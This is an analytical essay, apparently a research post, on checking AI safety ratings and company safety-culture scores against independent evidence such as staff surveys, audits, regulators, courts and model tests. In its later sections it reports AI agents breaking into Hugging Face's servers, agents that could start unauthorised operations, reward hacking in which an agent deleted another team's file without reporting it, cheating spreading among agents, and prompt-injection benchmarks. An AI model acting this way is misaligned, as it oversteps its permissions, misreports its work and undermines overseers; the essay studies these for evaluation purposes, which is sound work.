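The doctors will then diagnose 85 of the infected babies and 30 of the healthy ones. These 115 include all 100 babies with high CRP, because high CRP was enough for a diagnosis. CRP therefore seems to have found 100 of 115 cases, or 87%, with no false alarms. If procalcitonin were just as accurate as CRP but its errors were unrelated to CRP's, it would look much worse.

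| Test | True cases found | Healthy babies cleared | Apparent cases found | Apparently healthy babies cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP, part of the reference standard | 70% | 70% | 87% | 100% |
| Procalcitonin, with unrelated errors | 70% | 70% | 60% | 63% |

If a procalcitonin test made the same mistakes as CRP in every baby, its score would be inflated as much as CRP's, even though procalcitonin is not part of the reference standard.

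Nobody knows how much this affected the real studies. Chiesa and colleagues found them too poorly reported to combine into one estimate. Procalcitonin detected between 47% and 100% of cases, depending on the study, but the studies also differed in patients, timing and cut-offs. Only 2 of the 18 studies reported whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other, and 16 apparently chose their cut-offs after seeing the results.

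Medical researchers have developed rules to prevent these problems. QUADAS, a widely used checklist, covers whether the reference standard was independent of the new test and whether people interpreted each without knowing the other's result. Pavlou and colleagues recommend setting cut-offs in advance. They also describe a study of bladder tumours in which radiologists interpreted a scan before anyone carried out the standard examination, so the examination's result couldn't influence them.

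In *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation*, Kane (2013) applied the checklist outside hospitals, to three studies of police officers trained to recognise drug-impaired drivers. The officers examined suspects and predicted which type of drug a laboratory would find. All three studies failed the checklist's question about independence.

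In one study, officers made 682 drug predictions and obtained 434 confessions. If they predicted a drug whenever a driver confessed, 64% of their predictions could have come from the confession instead of the physical examination. A correct prediction would then be poor evidence that the examination worked. Safety culture researchers could make the same mistake if they interviewed staff but based their scores mainly on a well-known scandal.

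When there is no good reference standard, researchers can build one from several imperfect tests. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, advise leaving the new test out of that standard. They also review latent class models, which estimate the accuracy of several tests from the pattern of their agreement, without knowing who is ill. These models have to assume how the tests' errors are related, and models with different assumptions can fit the same data well but give different accuracy estimates.

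Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that investigating only the cases where two tests disagree gives biased results, and that experts typically advise against it. Suppose a safety rating and a culture measure both give three companies undeservedly low scores and disagree about a fourth. A researcher who investigates only the fourth will correct at most one error and miss the three shared ones. It would be better to also investigate some companies on which the scores agree.

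### Safety culture at nuclear plants

Nuclear power provides the most direct precedent for checking a culture measure against separate evidence. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared a survey of 2,876 staff at 63 American nuclear power sites, nearly every site in the country, with data on plant performance. The data included unplanned reactor shutdowns and information from the nuclear regulator.

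Sites with better culture scores tended to perform better, but the correlations were mostly weak to moderate, as one would expect when equipment, age and luck also affect a plant's record. With 63 sites, a correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. Yet at that strength, culture scores would account for only about 6% of the variation in performance. When researchers test many such correlations, a few will probably look significant by chance.

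The two sources were more separate than those in the railway study, where the same employees seem to have supplied both. An unplanned shutdown is a recorded event that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plant. But staff know when their reactor has shut down or an inspection has gone badly, and may rate the culture lower as a result. Inspectors may also look harder at a plant with a poor reputation. The shutdown data are therefore a more independent check than the inspection findings, although either could have influenced the survey answers.

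A modest correlation from a study like this can be better evidence of validity than the 0.92 correlation between the whistleblowing scores and the governance grades. The whistleblowing scores were part of those grades, so the two were likely to correlate, whereas the nuclear researchers could well have found no relationship.

### Which remedies work with nine companies?

Several of these remedies need far more companies than there are at the frontier of AI. With nine companies, a correlation must be at least 0.67 to be statistically significant, so a relationship as weak as those in the nuclear study would almost certainly go undetected. Other remedies depend on how researchers collect and score the evidence and would work even with a single company.

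| Remedy | Field | Would it work with nine companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether experts agree more with each other than with surveys | Corruption | No, the correlations would be too imprecise |
| Remove a halo statistically | Company reputation | No, there are too few companies to estimate its size |
| Estimate accuracy with latent class models | Medicine | No, and even large samples leave the assumptions in doubt |
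| Compare culture scores with recorded events | Nuclear power | Only if the relationship were very strong |
| Check when a rating changed and what had just been published | Corruption | Yes |
| Leave the new measure out of the criterion | Medicine | Yes, if raters publish separate scores for each part |
| Set scoring rules in advance and keep scorers from seeing the ratings | Medicine | Yes, though scorers may already know the companies' reputations |
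| Ask people about their own experience | Corruption | Yes |

Another advantage of asking people about their own experience is that each company can provide many answers. Suppose researchers survey a random sample of 200 technical staff at each of two companies, and 70% at one say they could delay a release over a safety concern, compared with 50% at the other. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large if the true figures were the same. The researchers could report the difference without calculating a correlation across companies, but they would still need to find out whether staff at both felt free to answer honestly.

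## Which evidence from inside the companies could provide a separate check?

People who work at an AI company know things that no news report or published policy contains, such as whether a manager ignored a warning last week. They could therefore catch mistakes in the public record that a safety rating and an outside culture score would both repeat. But being inside a company doesn't make a source independent. Employees read about their own employer, and outsiders usually need the company's permission to see its documents or interview its staff. It helps to ask the same five questions about every inside source:

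- Who chooses the people who answer or the documents that someone reads?
- Who controls access?
- Have the informants absorbed the company's public picture?
- Do the results allow a comparison between companies?
- Do they measure safety culture or something else?

### Staff surveys

AIWI has developed a staff survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey takes about 5 minutes, plus about 10 for an optional extension. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. AIWI asks them what concerns people might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and what reporting channels exist. These questions are clearly about safety culture, and all of the companies except Microsoft are in the AI Safety Index. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared by early December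 2026.

The survey doesn't record names or internet addresses, and every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works. This protects employees but makes it hard to confirm that respondents work at the companies. AIWI tries to confirm it by controlling how people reach the survey, asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and removing contradictory responses. It also monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although the web page that describes this monitoring promises "no metadata collection". AIWI probably means that it collects nothing that could identify anyone, but a nervous employee might not want to rely on that.

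A bigger problem is that employees choose whether to respond. Suppose half the staff at a company feel safe raising concerns and the other half are afraid to. If those who feel safe are twice as likely to respond, the survey will show that 67% feel safe. If those who are afraid are twice as likely to respond, perhaps because they have had nowhere else to complain, it will show 33%. More responses wouldn't fix this unless they came from the group that had responded less.

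AIWI also promises not to compare or rank companies. This rules out using the survey as a criterion in a ranking, but it probably makes the answers more honest. AIWI tells employees that making their employer look better or worse won't help or hurt the company. Many of them own shares in it, so they would have a financial reason to answer generously if their answers determined a public score.

Even if AIWI changed its mind, there might be too few respondents from each company. Suppose 300 people respond and half don't name their employer. If the rest are spread evenly over the six companies, each company has 25 respondents. If the true figure were 70%, a random sample of that size could easily give a result anywhere between 52% and 88%.

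AIWI supported research for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and the institute supports AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. These ties are less worrying than shared evidence, because the survey answers come from employees. They would matter more if most respondents heard about the survey because they already followed one of the two organisations.

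### When the company answers for its staff

In the Future of Life Institute's own survey, companies answer questions about themselves. The whistleblowing questions cover written rules and procedures, so even truthful answers give little evidence of whether employees trust those rules and procedures.

Companies' answers can also be too similar to distinguish one company from another. For an earlier edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked how independently the people who handle whistleblowing reports can investigate. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the most favourable of the three options, and all four said their policies protect people who report a concern in good faith. Yet in the summer 2026 index, xAI's whistleblowing policy scored far below those of the other three.

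The institute did not ask for the results of a staff survey in any of that edition's 16 whistleblowing questions. This is a strange omission, because its own benchmark is for at least 70% of staff to feel safe raising concerns. Asking for the results would be an easy improvement, but a company that ran its own survey would still choose the timing, wording and recipients.

A company could also choose which survey results to publish. Suppose the benchmark is 70% and the company's true figure is 68%. A survey of 100 randomly selected employees would still reach 70% about 37% of the time. If the company ran three such surveys and published only the best result, its chance of meeting the benchmark would rise to about 75%.

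It would be better if an outside organisation asked a random sample of staff at every company the same questions and committed in advance to publishing the results. Companies could still refuse to provide the staff lists it would need, but a company that took part couldn't choose the respondents or hide a bad result.

### Audits with confidential access

An auditor can go further than a survey by comparing what people say with the company's records. For example, an auditor could read the minutes of a meeting about releasing a model, then ask the engineers who attended whether anyone objected. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

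| Level | What the auditor can see and conclude | Is it feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mostly reaches conclusions about a particular AI system | Yes, this matches the best current practice |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
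| 3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted, and examines the full range of its systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
| 4 | Has enough access to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Depending on the audit's scope and level, auditors could get access to the inner workings of models, records of how the company trains them and allocates its computing power, governance records, and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team could read very sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

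Level 1 would probably help little in checking a culture measure, because a company can have one well-tested system and a bad culture. Level 2 is more promising because it covers the whole organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends examining safety culture in depth from time to time, since it changes more slowly than software. But an auditor who interviews ten engineers the company picked may learn only what the company wants outsiders to hear.

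The proposal also includes rules to protect auditors' independence, such as disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. These rules would reduce the company's influence but wouldn't necessarily separate auditors from raters, because the field is small. The proposal's co-authors include Robert Trager, one of the seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index, and two people from SaferAI. Auditors could therefore produce new evidence but judge it by much the same ideas of good practice as the raters.

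### A completed pilot at four companies

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already completed an assessment with confidential access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering February 16 to March 16, 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

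METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly have started small operations of this kind, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. This finding matters for safety, but it doesn't measure culture, since an agent might fail to escape because the staff are careful or because the agent isn't capable enough.

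The pilot gave METR more freedom than its earlier work with AI companies. Participants could not veto the public report, but they could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that it did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details.

Companies could also leave without anyone outside knowing until they approved the use of their non-public information, so readers can't tell whether only four companies started or others left after seeing how the assessment was going. If companies with worse practices were more likely to leave, the remaining ones would look better than the industry as a whole.

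METR disclosed that it needs good relationships with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but because of them, researchers can't use the public report to rank even those four. METR also wrote a private report for each company, and outsiders might be able to compare the companies if they could read those reports.

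Other assessments have examined a single company in more depth. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR also reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on risks from its own AI. Someone who works alongside a company's engineers for three weeks probably learns a lot about how they react to bad news. But these observations can't be used to compare companies unless the assessor records them in the same way at each one.

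### What European regulators can see

Unlike surveyors and invited auditors, regulators can demand information. The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with its AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's section on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits companies that sign the code to promoting a healthy risk culture. It lists seven examples of what this looks like. One is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns about severe risks, aware of how to raise them, and familiar with the company's safety framework. Another is that staff use the internal reporting channels and the company acts on what they report. Both are good measures of safety culture, but they are only examples, so a company can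 sign the code without ever surveying its staff.

Most of the detailed evidence goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, not the public. Companies must give the office unredacted reports on new models, except where national security law requires redactions. They must also keep records of their main decisions about severe risks and provide them on request. If a company used a staff survey to show that it had kept its promise on risk culture, the office could presumably ask to see the results. The public gets summaries of frameworks and model reports, from which companies can remove commercially sensitive information.

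Companies must also report serious incidents. After a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, a company normally has five days to send an initial report. It must later explain the root causes and include any related patterns it has found, such as near misses. The AI Office could learn something about a company's safety culture from whether it reports promptly and admits its mistakes. Outsiders would miss much of this because the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover these reports.

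The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement, including requests for information and access to models. The AI Office could eventually hold comparable evidence from many of the companies in the AI Safety Index. It could then check published ratings against confidential survey results and publish only how well they matched. This could provide a useful check without releasing any company's documents, though there is no sign that the office plans to do it.

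### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53 is a law, so companies can't opt out of it as they can with the European code. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it prohibits companies from retaliating against covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these concerns and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. An Illinois law, SB 315, has similar provisions.

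These rules should leave each company with records of when every report arrived, how long the investigation took and what changed afterwards. An auditor with access to these records could see whether people who raised concerns got a serious answer. But SB 53 exempts employees' reports to the authorities from California's public records law. From 2027, the state's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of those reports, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so no one will be able to use it to compare companies.

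AI companies could publish their own whistleblowing figures. The institute notes that some large companies do this annually, and names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of openness about their reporting systems. It gave all nine AI companies zero points for evidence that they regularly measure how well their reporting systems work, for example by tracking investigation times and cases of retaliation. They may still collect this information privately.

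A count of reports would be as hard to interpret as a count of leaks. It would be more useful to know what happened to each report and whether the person who made it would report again.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides some evidence that internal records can reveal problems before the news does. It covers 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but more than 80% of final reports went to someone outside. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it lasted a median of about three years. An auditor who read the internal reports could therefore have learned about some of these problems well before the public did.

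None of the 30 cases came from an AI company, and Beri and Baker drew their sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Those lists leave out concerns that companies resolved quietly, which would be evidence of a good culture, and concerns that nobody raised, which would be evidence of a bad one. Of these, internal records would contain only the concerns that were resolved, so a regulator would also need to talk to staff to learn what they hadn't raised.

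### What courts have disclosed

Litigation is an attractive source because courts can make companies hand over documents they would never show an auditor, and witnesses must answer questions under oath. But the cases in the AI Safety Index's evidence file have disclosed very little about internal safety decisions. None of the disputes at Google or Meta, for example, shows how managers responded when someone argued that an AI model wasn't safe enough to release.

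Court filings also contain each side's claims, which may be wrong. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI stopped being a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to society as well as its shareholders, in May 2024, but still described itself as one in court from November 2024 until at least May 2025. A researcher who relied on those filings as inside evidence would have repeated the mistake.

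A ruling is better evidence, because a judge has heard both sides. After a tribunal judge dismissed the Google sales employee's claims, someone who had counted them against the company's culture could reconsider. But a tribunal decides whether a company broke the law, and a manager can discourage people from speaking up without doing anything illegal.

Lawsuits against OpenAI and Google over users' suicides may provide more relevant evidence, and the institute reports that these cases are growing in number. If they reach discovery, the documents could show what staff knew about the risks before release and whether anyone listened to them. The lawsuits would still be a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company with many users will face more of them than a small one, and companies can settle before the most embarrassing documents become public.

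### An investigation on the company's terms

After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data.

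The investigators read material that no safety rating has used. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including the agents' raw reasoning. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI kept a lot of control over the investigation. It set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove any non-public information from the report. It also gave feedback on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They could describe the terms of their access, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report mentions. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators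 in future.

The agreed questions covered what the AI agents did and why. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the quality of its own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. Those topics would have provided the best evidence about safety culture. A culture researcher would want to know whether any employee noticed warning signs, whom they told, and what happened next.

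In comments on LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation*, one reader argued that the investigation should not be called independent, because OpenAI could remove text and METR needed future access. Another criticised the narrow scope and small team. A third replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return twice when their access proved insufficient.

These objections are fair, but a source that a company has influenced can still be a useful check if its errors differ from those of the measure it is checking. OpenAI's influence would probably make the report too favourable to OpenAI. A culture measure based on news reports is more likely to exaggerate a scandal, so if both reached the same harsh conclusion, it would be hard to explain the agreement by a shared error. The report would be a worse check on SaferAI's culture scores, because those scores are based on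 OpenAI's own framework and OpenAI has an interest in looking good in both documents.

The table compares the sources discussed so far, leaving the question of public influence for later.

| Source | Who chooses the people or documents? | Who controls access? | Does it compare companies? | Does it measure culture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI's staff survey | Staff who volunteer | AIWI | No | Yes, mainly speaking up |
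| The Future of Life Institute's company survey | The companies | The companies | Yes | Mostly written policy |
| METR's four-company pilot | The companies and METR | The companies | METR avoided it | Very little |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI, with some requests from the investigators | OpenAI | No | Very little |
| Records for the EU's AI Office | The companies, unless the office asks for more | The AI Office | Possibly, but not in public | In part |
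| Employees' reports under SB 53 | Employees who come forward | The company or the authorities | Not in public | In part |
| Court records | Lawyers and judges | The courts | Only companies in lawsuits | Occasionally |

No source in the table combines a fair choice of informants, a comparison between companies and a direct measure of culture. The AI Office could come closest by requiring every company to run the same staff survey, but the code doesn't oblige it to.

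### Staff and auditors also read the news

An employee of a large AI company sees only a small part of it. Someone who works on image generation may know about a dispute over cybersecurity testing only because a newspaper covered it. If a surveyor asks whether the company takes safety seriously, that employee's answer will depend partly on the same article that the raters read.

Publicised incidents affect people inside these companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the Hugging Face attack and similar events alarmed many researchers at the labs. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter as concerns grew. A survey that opened in August would probably have produced different answers from one that closed in June, even at a company whose culture hadn't changed.

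*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security leaders, makes the same point about its own results. Lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili notes in it that recent incidents involving loss of control of AI models all happened after the survey closed, and she was sure they would have influenced the results. Her respondents didn't work at AI companies, so they had less direct experience to weigh against the headlines than an engineer would.

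The earlier model can show how much this might matter. In the misleading world, a safety rating has a validity of 0.30 and a weight of 0.80 on irrelevant public evidence. Suppose a staff survey has a validity of 0.70 but also a weight of 0.30 on the same irrelevant evidence, because staff read the news. The two will correlate at

0.30 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.45.

If the staff paid no attention to the news, the correlation would be only 0.21. So even a fairly good survey could make a poor rating look more than twice as well supported as it should.

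Surveyors can reduce the problem by asking about recent personal experience. It is harder to answer "In the past six months, did you decide not to raise a safety concern?" from a newspaper than "Does your company have a good safety culture?", which people may answer by repeating what they have heard. This makes the survey more independent, but not completely, because headlines can still affect what people remember or consider a safety concern.

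News coverage can influence auditors in a different way, by affecting where they look. Suppose two companies both cut corners on security, but the press has reported it at only one. An auditor who has read the coverage asks that company for its security records and finds the problem. At the other company, the same auditor examines something else and misses the problem. Both audits are accurate about what the auditor checked, but their results differ because the press coverage did. Asking every company for the same core set of documents and interviews would help.

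The same employee can also be a source for both press reports and evidence from inside the company. AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. If one of these people also answered an anonymous staff survey, the survey and the news report would agree partly because both contained that person's account. In a sample of 25, each person's answer accounts for four percentage points.

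Companies can also make inside sources less independent by discouraging staff from talking to outsiders. OpenAI employees who believe Korbak's account of the October dismissals may be more careful about what they tell the next investigator, whether or not the account is right.

### What happens when inside findings come out

A finding from inside a company is separate from the public record only until someone publishes it. Suppose an auditor discovers in April that engineers at a company are afraid to delay a release, and publishes this in May. A rating from March couldn't have used the finding, so the finding is a fair test of that rating. But if a rating from June also criticises the company for ignoring its engineers, the agreement may only show that the raters read the audit.

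The Future of Life Institute probably used METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in its summer index, since METR published them early enough, on March 12 and May 8, 2026. The reviews therefore can't be assumed to be a separate check on Anthropic's summer grades. METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack on August 26, too late to affect the summer edition but early enough to affect the next one.

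The publication date can also be misleading, because parts of a finding may come out earlier. OpenAI had publicly described the attack before the investigators published their report. A culture score from mid-August could therefore reflect the attack, but not the new details about the agents' reasoning.

Publishing inside evidence is still good for most purposes, because it improves the public record and lets raters correct their mistakes. But checking the ratings then requires a new source.

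Auditors could preserve the check for longer by scoring several companies' cultures, depositing the results with a trusted third party, and publishing them only after the next safety ratings had come out. They would also have to keep the scores from leaking. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. A similar system could keep culture scores from raters who talk to the auditors.

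Sealing the scores shouldn't delay warnings about a danger. If auditors found that engineers were too frightened to report a serious flaw, the auditors would need to tell the company's board or a regulator immediately, but they could still keep the scores from the raters for a few months.

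## Can model tests and later events serve as a check?

Researchers can also test a company's models directly, without relying on its staff or documents. If an AI agent deletes a file that someone still needs, the log will show the deletion regardless of what newspapers have written about the developer or what its employees think of it. Results from such tests are less likely to repeat the errors that safety ratings and outside culture scores share.

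But the tests measure how a model behaves, which depends only partly on the company's safety culture. A company where engineers can speak up is probably more likely to hold back a model that cheats, but the model's behavior also depends on the training method, the budget, the model's size and some luck.

Suppose safety culture correlates at 0.4 with companies' results on model tests. A culture measure with a validity of 0.85 would then correlate with those results at about 0.34 (0.85 × 0.4), provided its errors were unrelated to the results. Researchers would need about 65 companies, not nine, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak.

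### Benchmarks that already count towards the index

The four outside benchmarks in the AI Safety Index's current-harms domain measure different things:

- **HELM Safety**, from Stanford University, combines five tests. They cover social bias, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and whether the model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.
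- **AIR-Bench**, also from Stanford, has 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories, based on government regulations and company policies. It measures how often a model refuses when it should.
- **TrustLLM** covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness.
- **The Center for AI Safety's dashboard** averages six tests: resistance to attacks on AI agents, refusal of hazardous virology questions, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deceptive or harmful behaviour in two sets of text-based games.

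The table gives the results that the Future of Life Institute showed its reviewers, with the grades they then gave for the whole domain.

| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Dashboard (lower is better) | Current-harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B− |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
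| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C− |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D− |
| Meta | Not available | Not available | Not available | Not available | D− |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

Anyone who checked the index against one of these benchmarks would be checking it partly against itself. This is easier to fix than the incorporation in the whistleblowing example, because the institute publishes a grade for each domain. A researcher can drop the current harms grade and average the other five. xAI, which came seventh overall, would then be roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Some contamination could remain, since reviewers who graded several domains may have seen the benchmark results before grading the others.

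The benchmarks add information that company documents lack. Alibaba Cloud's model had the best HELM Safety score and Z.ai's had the best AIR-Bench score, although neither company has published a safety framework and both got a D− overall.

xAI's model matched Google DeepMind's on three of the four benchmarks and beat it on the dashboard, yet xAI got an F for the domain and Google DeepMind got a C. The reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexualised images of real people, including children. Those reports are in another of the domain's indicators, which covers major safety incidents and companies' responses to them. Press coverage can therefore affect a grade even in the domain that looks most like a set of test results.

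Benchmarks also have their own errors. Google DeepMind's model scored 0.00 on BBQ, the social bias test in HELM Safety. Each BBQ question has three options, so guessing would get about a third of them right. The zero probably means that the scoring software, which requires an exact match, couldn't read the model's answers. The index leaves the zero out of Google DeepMind's average. Including it would lower the average from 0.87 to 0.70, close to Mistral's. Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also below chance, but the index kept it in Mistral's average. A newspaper is unlikely to have made the same mistakes.

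### Gray Swan's cheating test

One suitable check is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on safety tests, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. It has 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score on a task without doing it properly.

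Cawley (2026) gives the argument for testing this on ordinary tasks in the title of an article, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

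Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

The table compares four companies' tracker results with their July AI Safety Index scores and their 2025 SaferAI culture scores. Both sets of scores predate the tracker, so its results can't have influenced them.

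| Company | Index score | SaferAI culture score | Cheating rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 63% | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 15% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 12% | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 58% | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

Using the first model listed for each of the four companies, index scores and cheating rates correlate at −0.96, so the models of higher-rated companies cheat less. This appears to support the index. The correlation is barely statistically significant, because with four companies it has to be stronger than 0.95.

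When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaces Gemini 4 Neon, the correlation weakens to −0.64 and is no longer significant. Either choice is defensible, because Neon is a recent release, while Google's Flash models are usually cheaper and may have more users. A researcher could therefore pick Neon to validate the index or Flash to discredit it.

The two Google models are 54.8 percentage points apart. That exceeds the 50.1-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, the widest between any two companies if Neon represents Google. Google DeepMind's safety culture is unlikely to vary that much from one model to another. Differences in how the company trained the two models are a likelier explanation. Culture may still have played a part, since the company decided that Gemini 3.8 Flash was ready for release.

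SaferAI's culture scores do worse. With Neon representing Google, they correlate with the cheating rates at about +0.5, so companies with better culture scores tended to have models that cheated more. Without xAI, the correlation is close to zero. Four companies are too few to prove that the culture scores are wrong, but the cheating rates don't support them.

Small differences near the top mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

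Gray Swan isn't fully independent of the index. The dashboard's test of attacks on AI agents, called Agent Red Teaming, probably comes from a contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Towards AI's *actual status of ai agents safety in short not good* lists the contest's categories of failure, which closely match the index's description of the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the evidence for the index's previous edition, also names Gray Swan among companies' outside testers.

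Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though according to Faisal it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings rigorous enough to cite when they release a model. These sales don't make the cheating rates wrong, and Google is unlikely to have paid for a result as bad as 62.8%. But they are a reason to want the same result from a tester that has no customers among the companies.

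### Would another test put the companies in the same order?

One of Gray Swan's benchmarks produces a different order. It measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5%, according to *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. Anthropic's models came next. A researcher who chose this benchmark would have found less support for the index's order.

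A model's cheating rate also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company's model could therefore do well when tested as a single agent and badly when customers use it in teams.

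Testers also define and detect cheating differently, so one tester's rate can't simply replace another's. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute uses another AI model to look for this in the records of each run, and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases. Gray Swan's definition also includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal's purpose.

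One remedy is to choose the tests and models before seeing any results, and then report every result. For example, a researcher could commit to averaging the scores of every model a company released in the past year on three named benchmarks. Google's average would then include both Neon and Flash.

### Freezing the scores before the events

Later events can also serve as a check if researchers commit to their scores beforehand. They would score each company's culture from material published before a cut-off date and deposit the scores with a third party. After a set period, people who haven't seen the scores would record what happened at each company. The researchers could then compare those events with both the culture scores and the safety ratings.

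Scoring companies before the later events happen protects the scores from the kind of hindsight that led observers to find fault with Dell's culture after its results slumped. Scorers who know about a scandal will probably mark the company down even if they use only older documents.

The AI Safety Index comes close to meeting the first requirement, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. But the cut-off applied only to the evidence file, and the reviewers could have followed the news while they were grading. The report also mentions a July update to SaferAI's ratings, so the institute was still revising it after the cut-off. It would be safer to start counting events on the day the grades came out.

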